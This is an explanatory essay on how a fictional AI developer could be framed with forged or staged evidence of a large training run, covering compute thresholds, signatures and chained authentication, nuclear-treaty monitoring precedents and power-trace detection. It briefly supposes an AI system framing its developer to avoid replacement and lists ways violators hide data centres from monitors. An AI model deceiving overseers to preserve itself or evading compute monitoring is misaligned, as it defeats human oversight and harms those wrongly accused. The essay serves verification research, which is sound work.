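# Forged Evidence of Dangerous AI Capability: How an Innocent Developer Could Be Framed and How to Tell

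## What it means to frame an AI developer, and who might do it

Framing an AI developer means making it look guilty of building or using a dangerous AI system when it has not done so. The evidence might be a doctored computer log, a false sensor reading, a misleading test result, a leaked memo that nobody at the company wrote, or a real training run that somebody else arranged in the company's name. Framing is a problem within AI verification, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) describes as the ability of developers or third parties to check claims about how AI systems came about, how they behave and what they can do. The claim in doubt is usually the developer's own statement that it kept the rules, which may be a lie, but in a framing the developer's denial is true and the evidence against it is misleading.

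### The case of Developer D

Developer D is a fictional company that owns 10,000 AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models. A regulator receives a file alleging that D secretly used all of them for thirty days to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, and training compute is measured in FLOP.) The file contains a job log, some power readings, a test report on the model and a message from somebody who claims to work at D. D denies everything, but it would also do so if it were guilty.

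The verifier is whoever must judge the file, such as an inspector, a regulator, a journalist or perhaps a rival laboratory. The accuser is whoever presents it, and may be sincere, as when a newspaper prints a forged log in good faith.

Anyone can use the figures in the allegation to work out how fast each chip would have had to run. Thirty days are about 2.6 million seconds, so 10,000 chips have 2.6 × 10^10 chip-seconds between them. To perform 10^26 FLOP in that time, every chip would have to sustain about 3.9 × 10^15 operations per second for the whole month. Whether D's chips can do that depends on their model and on the number format that the run used. An accuser who chose 10^26 because it appears in a statute may not have calculated the speed it requires.

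*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts AI development as large-scale when it takes thousands of high-end chips several months. D's alleged run of ten thousand chips for one month takes as much computation as five thousand chips for two months, so it falls within the range that the paper's proposals are meant to oversee. It would also have been among the largest of its day, since the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the law blog Inside Privacy's summary of that report.

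### Four ways for an innocent developer to look guilty

Forged evidence is a record, measurement or document that somebody made or altered to show an event that never happened. In D's case, the job log might list thirty days of training on machines that were idle or serving customers that month. Because no training run happened, the machines' other records (power, cooling, network traffic, staff rotas) should conflict with the log, unless the forger altered those too.

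Staged activity is harder to expose because the event is real. Somebody with an engineer's stolen login starts an actual training job on D's chips, or rents chips elsewhere in D's name. The power readings are then correct and the log is authentic, and only the name on the order is false. A verifier who correctly finds that the records are genuine may not go on to check who placed the order. Baker and colleagues list a related problem among the challenges for any AI agreement, which is how to tell whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a violation. They suggest relying on reporting duties, so that a provider who should have noticed a violation but didn't report it looks complicit. That rule is meant for guilty parties, but in a staged run it would also count against a D whose only failing was poor security.

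Selective evidence consists of true results presented without the conditions that change their meaning, so every sentence in a report based on it could pass a fact-check. For example, the test report on D's model might show it giving competent help with a dangerous pathogen, but omit that the testers had first removed its safeguards.

A false alarm involves no intent to deceive. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point out that an inspector who knows how much energy reaches a data centre can estimate how many FLOP it performed, but they warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. If an inspector assumes that all of D's electricity went into training, when half of it went into answering customers' questions, the inspector will sincerely report a training run that is partly or wholly imaginary.

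These kinds can mix in practice. For example, a hostile party can pick up an honest error and pass it on without the correction. A guilty developer can also claim that the evidence is forged, so the possibility of framing is a reason to check the file but is never enough on its own to dismiss it.

### Why anyone counts FLOP

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights by running examples through the model on chips, measuring the error, adjusting the weights to reduce it, and repeating this a huge number of times. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a finished model. Inference is the use of a trained model, as when a customer types a question and the model computes an answer. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, such as a set of tasks that measures how much it would help someone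 build a weapon.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that argues for a global pause mechanism, objects to judging danger by evaluations alone because tests miss failures nobody thought to test for. It proposes measuring compute instead. This might work because, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains, a model's training error falls predictably as training compute rises, so compute can roughly stand in for capability. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five practical reasons: frontier models require compute, large clusters are hard to hide, governments can deny access to hardware in a way they cannot with data or algorithms, compute is measurable, and few companies supply it. According to the brief, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

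Training compute is still a loose proxy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using it alone because different kinds of model need very different amounts, better algorithms make thresholds obsolete, and compute predicts risk poorly without information about how people distribute and use a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) relays four ways a developer can get frontier capability while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model, or using unusually large amounts of compute for inference.

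Genuine proof of a 10^26 FLOP run would show that D spent a great deal on computing, but not whether the model is dangerous. Proof that no such run took place would not show that D has nothing dangerous. Someone who wants to use compute to make D look dangerous need not produce a dangerous model, or any model. A number and some records that seem to support it may be enough. There is no reason for the papers on thresholds to dwell on this, because they are about developers who try to stay below the threshold.

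### What the law makes of the number

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Such a model is classed as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties that include risk assessment, mitigation and the reporting of serious incidents. The European Commission can also put a model in this class by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, so evidence other than a FLOP count can matter too. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026), reporting for the news service MLex in April, wrote that tens of models would probably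 pass the compute threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A model trained with exactly 10^26 operations therefore doesn't meet the definition, but any later fine-tuning would make it a frontier model.

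The same statute requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which developers and members of the public can report a "critical safety incident". This channel would be an obvious choice for an accuser, but the term covers only deaths or injuries from stolen weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model that deceives its own developer in ways that raise catastrophic risk. A large training run does not qualify, even if it is secret, so D's accuser would have to allege more.

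Neither threshold forbids a run of D's alleged size. Crossing one brings duties, so the damaging part of the accusation is that the run was secret. Some proposals for international agreements would go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight and finds numerical thresholds in four. Two of the four would prohibit D's run outright, with bans starting at 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The other two would ban runs from 10^27 FLOP and call for licensing or monitoring from 10^25. The same file could therefore describe a paperwork offence in one legal setting and a treaty violation in another.

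D would probably have no official measurement to cite in its defense. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that compute rules in the three jurisdictions it examines rely on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical mechanism for checking them. The paper is concerned with developers who under-report, but we can infer from its finding that an honest figure has no more official backing than a dishonest one.

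### Five kinds of mark on a record

Anyone can edit a digital record without leaving a trace, so a verifier often looks for cryptographic marks. Five of these are very common.

A **hash** is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a file. Changing one character of D's job log produces a different hash. If the formula is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash or to recover an unknown file from its hash.

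A **commitment** is a hash of a record that the record's owner publishes, or gives to someone else, at a known time. It fixes the contents of the record without revealing them. The owner usually adds random digits before hashing so that outsiders cannot guess the contents and check their guess against the hash. If D commits to its log every night and later reveals the entry for 3 March, anyone can check that the entry has not changed since that night, but not that it was true when D committed to it.

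A **digital signature** uses a pair of keys. Only the holder of the private key can make the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A memo with D's valid signature came from D or from someone else who had D's private key.

A **shared-key code** uses one secret key both to make the mark and to check it. It protects against outsiders but can't settle a dispute between the people who hold the key. If a regulator can use such a key to check the readings from a sensor at D's site, the regulator can also invent readings that pass the check. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem for nuclear-treaty data.

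An **attestation** is a signed statement by a chip about itself or about the software it runs. According to Baker and colleagues, it relies on secure boot, which lets the chip start only with approved system software, and on a private key inside the chip that the chip's owner cannot read or overwrite without leaving traces. Some chips also have Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other, with a signature to confirm that the result came from that program. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief extends the idea to power meters that could attest to their own readings. How far an attestation can be trusted depends on how hard the chip is to break into, and Baker and colleagues expect present implementations to be hackable.

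### Who would gain

Someone who successfully frames a developer benefits from the penalties imposed on it. For a serious violation of an AI agreement, Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or kinetic attacks. For ambiguous findings, they suggest milder responses that escalate from requests for clarification to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, and then temporary pauses of computing clusters and partial penalties. This gradual escalation is sensible, but it means that unresolved doubt, even without a conviction, could be enough for an accuser who only wants D to lose time.

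A commercial rival is the simplest suspect, because competitors gain time if D's cluster stands idle for three months. The effect of competition on companies' behaviour in this industry is well documented. Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading companies rushed out products and fell short of their own safety commitments. The idea that a company would fabricate evidence against another is conjecture, based on how much it would stand to gain.

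A state could frame a foreign AI developer to slow its work or to obtain information through the resulting inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats the fear that transparency makes a state less secure as the central political obstacle to some AI agreements. A false accusation that forced a data centre open to inspection would exploit that vulnerability. Outside AI, both staged attacks and forged evidence are well documented. In 1939 German operatives staged an attack on their own radio station at Gleiwitz and blamed Poland. In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger, which had been presented as evidence of a weapons programme, were not authentic. The idea that a state might do this to an AI developer is an extrapolation from those cases.

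Insiders have grievances, and they may also have a financial motive. Wasil and colleagues propose paying for verified information about AI violations, on the model of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30% of the sanctions resulting from their information. In one case, three people shared $83 million after revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customer funds. The case shows how much an accusation can be worth, but it is no evidence that informants tend to invent things, since those three were right. An aggrieved employee who fabricates evidence about a training run remains hypothetical, though an employee would know better than any outsider what D's real memos look like.

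An AI system pursuing its own ends might incriminate its developer to avoid being replaced, or direct inspectors to another company to avoid being inspected itself. California's legislators list a model deceiving its developer as a critical incident, but the idea that a model would use deception to frame someone is conjecture.

The last candidate is a state that wants nothing from D but would like to see two other states fight. Cold War strategists such as Herman Kahn used the term "catalytic war" for a war between two powers that a third party sets off, for instance with an anonymous attack that the victim blames on its main enemy. In the AI version, two states have agreed to limit training. The third state forges proof that a developer in one of them is running a secret project, and gets it to the other through a newspaper that believes it or a friendly intelligence service. The penalties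 that Baker and colleagues list, which go as far as physical attack, show how the quarrel could escalate. But strategists reasoned about catalytic war in advance, as a possible danger, and the AI version is an analogy to that reasoning.

### A literature about hiding

Most of what researchers know about checking AI developers comes from assuming the developer is guilty. Wasil and colleagues assume that one party is "explicitly attempting to 'hide'" data centres or training. They pair each method for detecting violations from outside with a way to evade it, such as burying the data centre, pumping its heat into a large body of water, buying through shell companies or using older chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as ways to give one party confidence that another is following the rules, "typically by detecting violations".

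Baker and colleagues' framework again reflects a worry about hiding, since the party under inspection, the prover, tries to prove its compliance "(perhaps falsely)", but they also assessed each mechanism for its rate of false alarms. Harack and colleagues give a section to the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims. D faces this burden because it has to show that something did not happen. The most direct way is compute accounting, which means showing that declared work explains all of its cluster's capacity.

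Results about hiding do not always apply to framing. Baker and colleagues reason that a cheat will target the weakest check, and they recommend up to six largely independent layers of verification, from features inside the chips to interviews with staff. Adding layers helps catch a cheat, since any one of them may detect the cheating, but it also creates more places where an error can occur or a forger can plant evidence against an innocent developer. If each of six independent layers wrongly flagged an innocent developer 2% of the time (an invented rate), at least one would do so in about 11% of inspections. Each added layer therefore makes the forger's task easier if the verifier treats any single alarm as decisive, but harder if the verifier investigates why the other layers raised no alarm, because the forger must then corrupt those as well.

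## Who could have made the evidence

A verifier cannot check the claim "D secretly trained a dangerous model" because it gives no date, place or machine, so no record could contradict it. Before examining any log or meter, the verifier needs a narrower claim and a list of everyone who could have produced the evidence for it.

### Making the accusation specific

*Witnessd* (Condrey, 2026) presents software for proving that a person typed a document, and offers a useful test for allegations that dispute such proof. An allegation is specific only if it names a concrete mechanism, identifies a bounded time window, implies a level of capability and allows an independent test. The claim that someone with administrator access set a particular machine's clock back between 14:00 and 14:47 is specific, because an investigator can check it, while the suggestion that someone might have backdated a document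 is not. The test is a definition, and Condrey's experiments concern the typing software, so the test's value for AI evidence rests on argument alone.

D's accuser can meet the same standard. Suppose that the job log in the file contains this line:

> 3 March, 02:14 | job 4417 started | 10,000 chips | account train-ops

The accusation then becomes that somebody at D used the account train-ops to start job 4417 through D's scheduler (the program that assigns work to chips), and that the job occupied all 10,000 chips for thirty days, until 2 April. This would have required control of that account and chips fast enough to sustain the 3.9 × 10^15 operations per second that the alleged total requires. An independent test has to use records that the accuser did not supply, such as the electricity company's meter data or the invoices of customers who were renting those chips in March.

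A specific claim can still be false. A forger can easily invent an account name, and a clever one will choose details that can't be disproved from surviving records, such as a cluster that D has since scrapped. But each added detail is another chance to make a mistake. Honest informants often know only part of what happened, perhaps the month but not the cluster, so the verifier should ask questions about a vague accusation before dismissing it.

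### One line under two kinds of key

Anyone with a text editor could have written the line above. A cryptographic mark shortens the list of possible authors, and some kinds of mark shorten it more than others.

Suppose first that D's logging machine and the regulator share a secret key. The machine uses a public formula to compute a short code from each log line and the key, and the regulator checks the code by repeating the calculation. The regulator could therefore invent job 4417 and give it the same code D's machine would have produced.

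If the regulator's staff know that none of them wrote a line with a valid code, they can conclude that it came from D's side or from a thief. A court doesn't know that, so it can conclude only that somebody with the key wrote the line. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories described this gap in *Authentication codes that permit arbitration*. The receiver can forge a message and attribute it to the sender, who knows he has been deceived but cannot prove it to anyone else. The same gap lets a guilty sender disown a message he really sent, so a shared-key code would fail an honest regulator facing a guilty D as badly as it would fail an innocent D facing a dishonest regulator.

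A digital signature uses one key for signing and another for checking. D's machine computes a hash of the line and transforms the hash with D's private key. The regulator reverses the transformation with D's public key, computes its own hash of the line and compares the two hashes. If the line for job 4417 carries D's valid signature, it came from D's logging machine, someone who could make that machine sign, or someone with a copy of the private key. This rules out the regulator, the journalist and the rival laboratory unless they stole the key.

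### Seismometers on foreign soil

Nuclear negotiators faced this question decades before anyone proposed to inspect AI developers, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) uses their experience as a case study for AI treaties. To check a ban on all nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union might each have placed seismometers on the other's territory. In the literature, the host is the country where an instrument stands, and the monitor is the country that relies on its readings.

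Omura explains in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* that the host might suspect the instruments of sending intelligence home along with the seismic data, so it wanted to read everything they transmitted. The monitor needed to know that the host had not replaced the readings of an explosion with those of a quiet day. Under Simmons's proposal, a tamper-proof module inside the seismometer would sign each block of data and send it to both countries, and perhaps to the United Nations as well. The host could then read the data but not forge them.

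Simmons (1985) notes in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that if the monitor and host shared a single key, a host who held it in advance could forge messages undetectably. The monitor would have to withhold the key until each transmission was over, and until then the host would have to trust that the unreadable message contained nothing improper. With two keys, the host can read each message without waiting and still cannot forge one.

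Simmons found, however, that a signature can carry a secret message. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a scheme the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The scheme's messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. But a sender might hold two private keys whose signatures both pass the check with one public key. Signing with the first key could mean 0 and signing with the second could mean 1, and ten such bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000. An onlooker would see only valid signatures on the agreed messages.

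His larger version of the trick uses a signature scheme by Taher ElGamal, in which the signer has a secret number u and picks a fresh random number r for each message m. The signature consists of two numbers, x and y, where x = w^r mod p for a public prime p and a public base w, and y solves m = ux + ry mod (p − 1). To send a hidden message, the signer uses it in place of r, and a partner who knows u can solve the equation to recover it. But u is the signing key, so the partner can also sign anything in the signer's name. A valid signature therefore narrows the possible signers to one party only if that party has never shared its private key.

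### A chain that nobody can forge alone

The signed seismometer protects the monitor from the host, but it may leave the host exposed. If the monitor built the module and kept a copy of its private key, it could fabricate the trace of an explosion, sign it and frame the host for breaking the treaty.

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) describes a way to produce data that the host and the monitor can each trust, even if both are deceitful. The method chains together two or more private authentication channels, so each participant has to trust only the link it contributed.

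In a two-party version, the host and the monitor might each supply a signing device whose private key the other does not know. Every reading passes through both devices, and both sides accept it only if both signatures are valid. Without the other's key, the host cannot forge readings to hide an explosion, and the monitor cannot forge them to invent one. A third country or an international body that wants its own assurance can add another device. None of the data has to be secret.

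Simmons claims three results for the scheme. First, an undetectable forgery requires the cooperation of all the parties. Second, outside arbiters can be logically persuaded that the data are authentic, because a forgery would have needed the help of the party that now denies them. Third, no party can weaken the others' confidence by acting alone. If a host published its own private key so that it could later claim that anybody might have signed, the monitor could still rely on its own signature.

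For D, the chain might consist of three devices, one each from D, the regulator and a neutral body, all signing the scheduler's log as it grows. A rival that wanted to plant job 4417 would have to steal three keys or corrupt three organisations, and a dishonest regulator could not plant it without D's help. But somebody has to install the devices before the dispute begins. They cannot show whether a file without these signatures is genuine, though if D's genuine logs all carry three, a line with none looks suspicious.

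Simmons also limited the problem by assuming that a working data acquisition system existed and that all the deception lay in manipulating its data, through forgery, modification or retransmission. The chain defeats forged evidence but does not guard against staged activity. If someone sets off a large conventional explosion near the seismometer, every device in the chain will correctly sign a genuine record of it. If someone with a stolen login starts a real training job on D's chips, all three devices will sign job 4417.

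### What a valid signature leaves open

The obvious way to get around a signature is to steal the private key. Pierson and Robertson (2015), in *Authentication Without Secrets*, use the word "brittleness" because such systems fail completely when someone obtains the secret and can impersonate its owner. The thief can also choose the date. Someone who copies D's key on 20 March can sign a line dated 3 March, and nothing in the signature will show that it was forged.

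The remedy is independent evidence of when a record was made. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a protocol for signed records of what AI systems decide and do, does not let a date written by the signer restore a record's standing once the verifier has revoked the key. Nightly commitments would give D such evidence. If the log that matches the hash published on the night of 3 March does not contain job 4417, somebody added the line later, and a valid signature on it is then evidence that the key was stolen or misused.

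The verifier may also be holding the wrong public key. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes this weakness in a Sandia device that watches sealed containers of nuclear material. The device created its own keys and sent the public one to the inspectors over a network that the facility's operator controlled. The operator could intercept it, substitute its own key, and then alter and re-sign every later message. To prevent this, a signing authority vouched for each device's key when inspectors first set up the device. The paper treats the operator as the adversary, but an accuser could use the same method to frame D. An accuser who gets its own public key onto a register under D's name can sign anything as D, and so can whoever runs the register. The verifier should find out who registered D's key, when, and whether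 D confirmed it through some other route.

*Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12* (Baldwin, 2016) covers unattended instruments that measure spent nuclear fuel. If an inspection finds signs that someone may have opened the casing, inspectors must distrust all data the instrument has released since the last clean inspection, even if every signature is valid, because the intruder may have copied the signing key. This rule makes sense when the operator has something to hide, but it would also let a saboteur scratch the casing of a power meter to discredit weeks of readings that would have shown D's machines were idle. A verifier should distrust readings from a meter with damaged seals whether they help or hurt D, and should not count the damage itself against D without knowing who had access to the meter. Baldwin also assumes a single user of the data and does not cover instruments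 that serve several parties, which a dispute between D and a regulator would require.

Finally, Abak states that a producer with a valid key can issue a correctly signed false report or leave events out. At D, a disgruntled engineer with access to the scheduler could do this without management's involvement by entering a job that never ran. The logging machine would sign it automatically along with the rest of that night's entries.

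*AIREP* separates four records that people tend to confuse: a decision, the instruction that follows, the action a machine reports taking, and the effect somebody observes afterwards. This guards against treating evidence of one as evidence of the next. The line about job 4417 is at best a machine's report that a job started. It does not show that the job ran for thirty days, that it was a training job, or that it performed 10^26 FLOP.

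### How test-ban monitoring chose

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, relies on a worldwide network of stations called the International Monitoring System. Many countries need to check the stations' data, and if they did so with a shared key, any of them could forge evidence of an explosion on a neighbour's territory. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia paper, recommended public-key methods for multilateral regimes of this kind and advised authenticating the data at all critical stations. In another Sandia paper, *Comprehensive test ban treaty international monitoring system security threats*, Craft explains that the network's success depends on international confidence in it as well as on whether it works.

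The International Monitoring System adopted digital signatures. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), each station generates its key pair inside a security token and sends the public key to a certificate authority. The International Data Centre and the national data centres can both check the signatures. The same rules cover commands to the stations, including orders to run a calibration, because a forged command could make a working instrument produce a misleading record.

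The Centre does not use data with failed signatures to detect events. This keeps out crude forgeries, but it also means a saboteur can remove readings that would have cleared the host just by corrupting a station's signatures. Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background signal and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network, so a forger with one station's key would still have to explain why the other stations recorded nothing.

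Shared keys remained in use where signatures were too demanding. The first generation of the device that Coram and colleagues describe used them because its battery had to last several years, and because simpler electronics are easier for a suspicious inspector to take apart and examine. In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, Mukhortova and Afonin suggest that the tablets inspectors would carry during on-site test-ban inspections use shared-key codes for large volumes of routine data and signatures for critical evidence. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014), in *Novel Authentication*, combine both kinds of key in a device for monitoring warheads. The device checks that data came from authentic equipment, then signs them and passes them through the host to the monitor.

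Dividing data into routine and critical would work badly for D. On 3 March, job 4417 would be one routine line among thousands, and nobody would know that an accusation would later centre on it. D could instead hash the whole night's log and sign the hash. This takes only one signature a night and gives every line the protection that Mukhortova and Afonin would reserve for critical evidence.

### When the accused claims forgery

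D will probably reply that the line is a fake. The four-part test applies to that reply too, and "anyone could have typed this" fails it in the same way the original accusation did. D could make a more specific claim, such as that somebody with administrator access to the log server inserted job 4417 between D's commitments on the nights of 2 and 3 March. An investigator can test this against the server's login records, a forensic copy of its disk and the hashes that outsiders hold.

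Condrey sorts capabilities into four levels: ordinary user access, administrator access, control of the operating system's core, and control of outside infrastructure such as a timestamping service. The verifier can use the level a forgery required to work out whom to suspect. If it required only an ordinary login, hundreds of people may have been able to make it. If it required the cooperation of an independent timestamping company, D is making a serious allegation against that company, and the verifier can ask the company to respond.

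Several pieces of evidence are harder to explain away than one if they are independent. Condrey defines two components as independent if no single party controls both ways of checking them, no shared secret or common flaw exposes both, and breaking one does not help break the other. If D's job log and power readings both sit on a server that one administrator runs, a single break-in would be enough to explain both, so the verifier should count them as one piece of evidence.

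Requiring equal detail from both sides would still be unfair to D. Condrey designed the test to protect genuine evidence from vague doubts, so it favours whoever presents the evidence. An innocent developer who first sees a forged log in a newspaper knows that the job never ran, but may have no idea who wrote the line, when, or with what access. A guilty developer with a good security team might offer a far more detailed story. The verifier can reduce the imbalance by giving D the material it needs to be specific: the original file with its metadata instead of a screenshot, the signatures and the public key used to check them, and the surrounding log entries. If D still cannot name a mechanism, the forgery defence remains unproven, but this is not evidence that the accusation is true.

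### The possible forgers

The table below lists who could fabricate each type of evidence. An insider is anyone who works at D or has legitimate access to its systems. An outsider is anyone else, including a rival, a foreign state or the accuser, but not the verifier. Many entries are inferences from how the marks work, since the treaty papers seldom discuss who might frame an innocent host.

A verifier can compare the rows to narrow the list of suspects. If one party forged the whole file, that party must appear in the row for every item, so a single well-protected item may exclude most suspects. This method fails if several forgers worked together or if somebody added one false item to an otherwise genuine file.

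| Evidence against D | Insider at D | Verifier's staff | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job log with no mark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Job log under a key that D shares with the verifier | Yes, with access to the key or the logging machine | Yes, with access to the key | Only with a stolen key or a break-in |
| Job log under D's signature | Yes, with access to the private key or the logging machine | Only with a stolen key, a break-in or a false key registered in D's name | Same as for the verifier's staff |
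| Power reading signed by a meter that the verifier supplied | By breaking into the meter or feeding it a false input | Yes, if they kept a copy of the key or hid software inside | By breaking in, by false input, or as the meter's manufacturer |
| Power reading signed in a chain by D, the verifier and a neutral body | Only by false input, or if all three collude | Same as for an insider | Same as for an insider |
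| Attestation from one of D's chips | Only by defeating the chip's protection or misusing the software it vouches for | Same as for an insider | Same as for an insider, plus a manufacturer able to certify false keys |
| Unsigned test report on D's model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test report signed by a testing laboratory | Only with the laboratory's key or by tampering with the model under test | Yes, if the verifier runs the laboratory | Yes, if the outsider runs the laboratory or has its key |
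| Unsigned memo or message | Yes, and best placed to imitate the style | Yes | Yes |
| Real training run staged in D's name | Yes, with access to a suitable account | With a stolen login, or by renting chips under D's name | Same as for the verifier's staff |

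## Checking compute records and training runs

Job 4417 supposedly performed 10^26 FLOP on D's 10,000 chips between 3 March and 2 April. A verifier can test that claim before finding out who wrote the log line, because the chips' top speed limits how much computation they could have done in that time.

### Could D's chips have done it?

Suppose that each of D's chips can perform at most 10^15 operations per second in the number format D uses for training, which is about right for an Nvidia H100. No real run keeps up that speed, because the chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for one another. The fraction of top speed that a job achieves is its utilisation, and 40% is a plausible figure for large-scale training. In thirty days D's cluster could then perform:

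> 10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10^25 FLOP

That is a tenth of the alleged 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 290 days at the same rate. Even if every chip had run at top speed all month, D would have reached only 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A published estimate supports the same conclusion. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 H100s for ninety days at 34% utilisation. At the rounded speed used above, that cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so the estimate includes some spare capacity. D had one-sixth as many chips for one-third of the time.

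The result depends on the chip and the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the top speed of the A100, an older Nvidia chip, as 19.5 trillion operations per second in one format and 624 trillion in another. If D's chips had a top speed near 10^16 operations per second, the alleged run would be possible at 40% utilisation. The verifier should therefore get the chip model from the seller's records rather than the accuser's file.

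An accuser who loses this argument can reply that D did the rest of the work elsewhere. Developers who want to hide their work might well do this, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that they could split it across several data centres or cloud providers to obscure the total. But this is a new accusation, and the accuser needs to say where and when the work was done, and on which machines.

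Passing the capacity check is very weak evidence that a record is genuine. If the figure in the file had been 10^25 FLOP, D's chips could have done that much computation in the time, and the total would still have reached the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. A forger who first calculated what D's chips could do would probably choose that number.

### What the forger would have to add

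To make the figure of 10^26 plausible, a forger has to invent chips, time or power. The run would need about 96,000 chips like D's to fit the existing dates. Without extra chips, it would need more than nine months of log entries, and D's cluster could have done no other work in that time.

More chips would also need more electricity. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a measurement of H100 servers that peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kilowatts. Each server holds eight chips, so D's 10,000 chips would draw at most about 10.5 megawatts, not counting cooling. The imaginary 96,000 chips would draw about 100 megawatts. Someone would have had to supply and bill for the extra 90 megawatts and remove the heat.

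A forger can write any number into a job log, but the records that ought to agree with it belong to different people:

| Record | Who can write or change it | What it shows | Can it separate training from other work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler log | D's administrators and anyone with their logins | Account, start time, number of chips | Only by the job's label, which is whatever somebody typed |
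| Cloud bill | The cloud provider | Which hardware a customer rented and for how long | Roughly, from the size and length of the rental |
| Power readings | Whoever controls the meter or its data | Energy use over time | Fairly well in simulations, with at least two readings a second; poorly with hourly ones |
| Chip purchases | Seller, buyer and shipper | The most computing D could have done | No |
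| Satellite images | The satellite's operator and whoever captions the image | Buildings, cooling plant, power lines | No |

A cloud bill is good evidence of how much compute a customer used. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter the technical records behind the bill, such as hardware type and hours of use. The provider can alter them, though, and it may not be neutral. Many leading AI companies run large clouds or partner with companies that do, as Heim and colleagues point out, so D's provider may have a stake in one of D's rivals.

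The same paper describes two ways to estimate how much computing a customer used. The theoretical method multiplies the hardware's top speed by the hours rented and an assumed utilisation. The empirical method uses measurements from the machines, such as how busy each chip was. Both give an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have split the hardware among several jobs.

Providers can also try to classify a job from its size, its steadiness and the traffic between machines. Researchers have reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing between AI jobs that used ten different model designs, but mostly on jobs they ran themselves, in tidier conditions than a commercial cloud offers. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator. A provider that wrongly reported 5% of 1,000 lawful jobs would put fifty innocent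 customers under suspicion.

Satellite images are even weaker evidence, and Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to their six layers of verification. An image can show that a building exists, but not who rents it or what its chips are doing. Floor area is also a poor guide to computing power. A single rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). That is about as much as 25 of the H100 servers above. The easiest way to misuse an image would be to falsely caption a real one, for example by presenting another company's construction site as D's secret data centre. Land records and the builder's contracts would expose this fairly quickly.

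Images may help D more than its accuser. If the file claims that 96,000 chips ran at D's site in March, and images from that month show no substation or cooling plant large enough to support them, the images count against the claim. But they can't rule out an undiscovered second site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because covert sites may be hard to detect and partly because new training methods let many scattered sites work together.

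### Reading a power trace

During large-scale training, power use rises and falls about once a second, because the chips all calculate at once, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that tracks this cycle as it speeds up and slows down. On simulated readings, using five minutes of data at a time, it caught at least 96% of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them. It wrongly flagged 1% of five-minute windows from sites that mainly ran inference.

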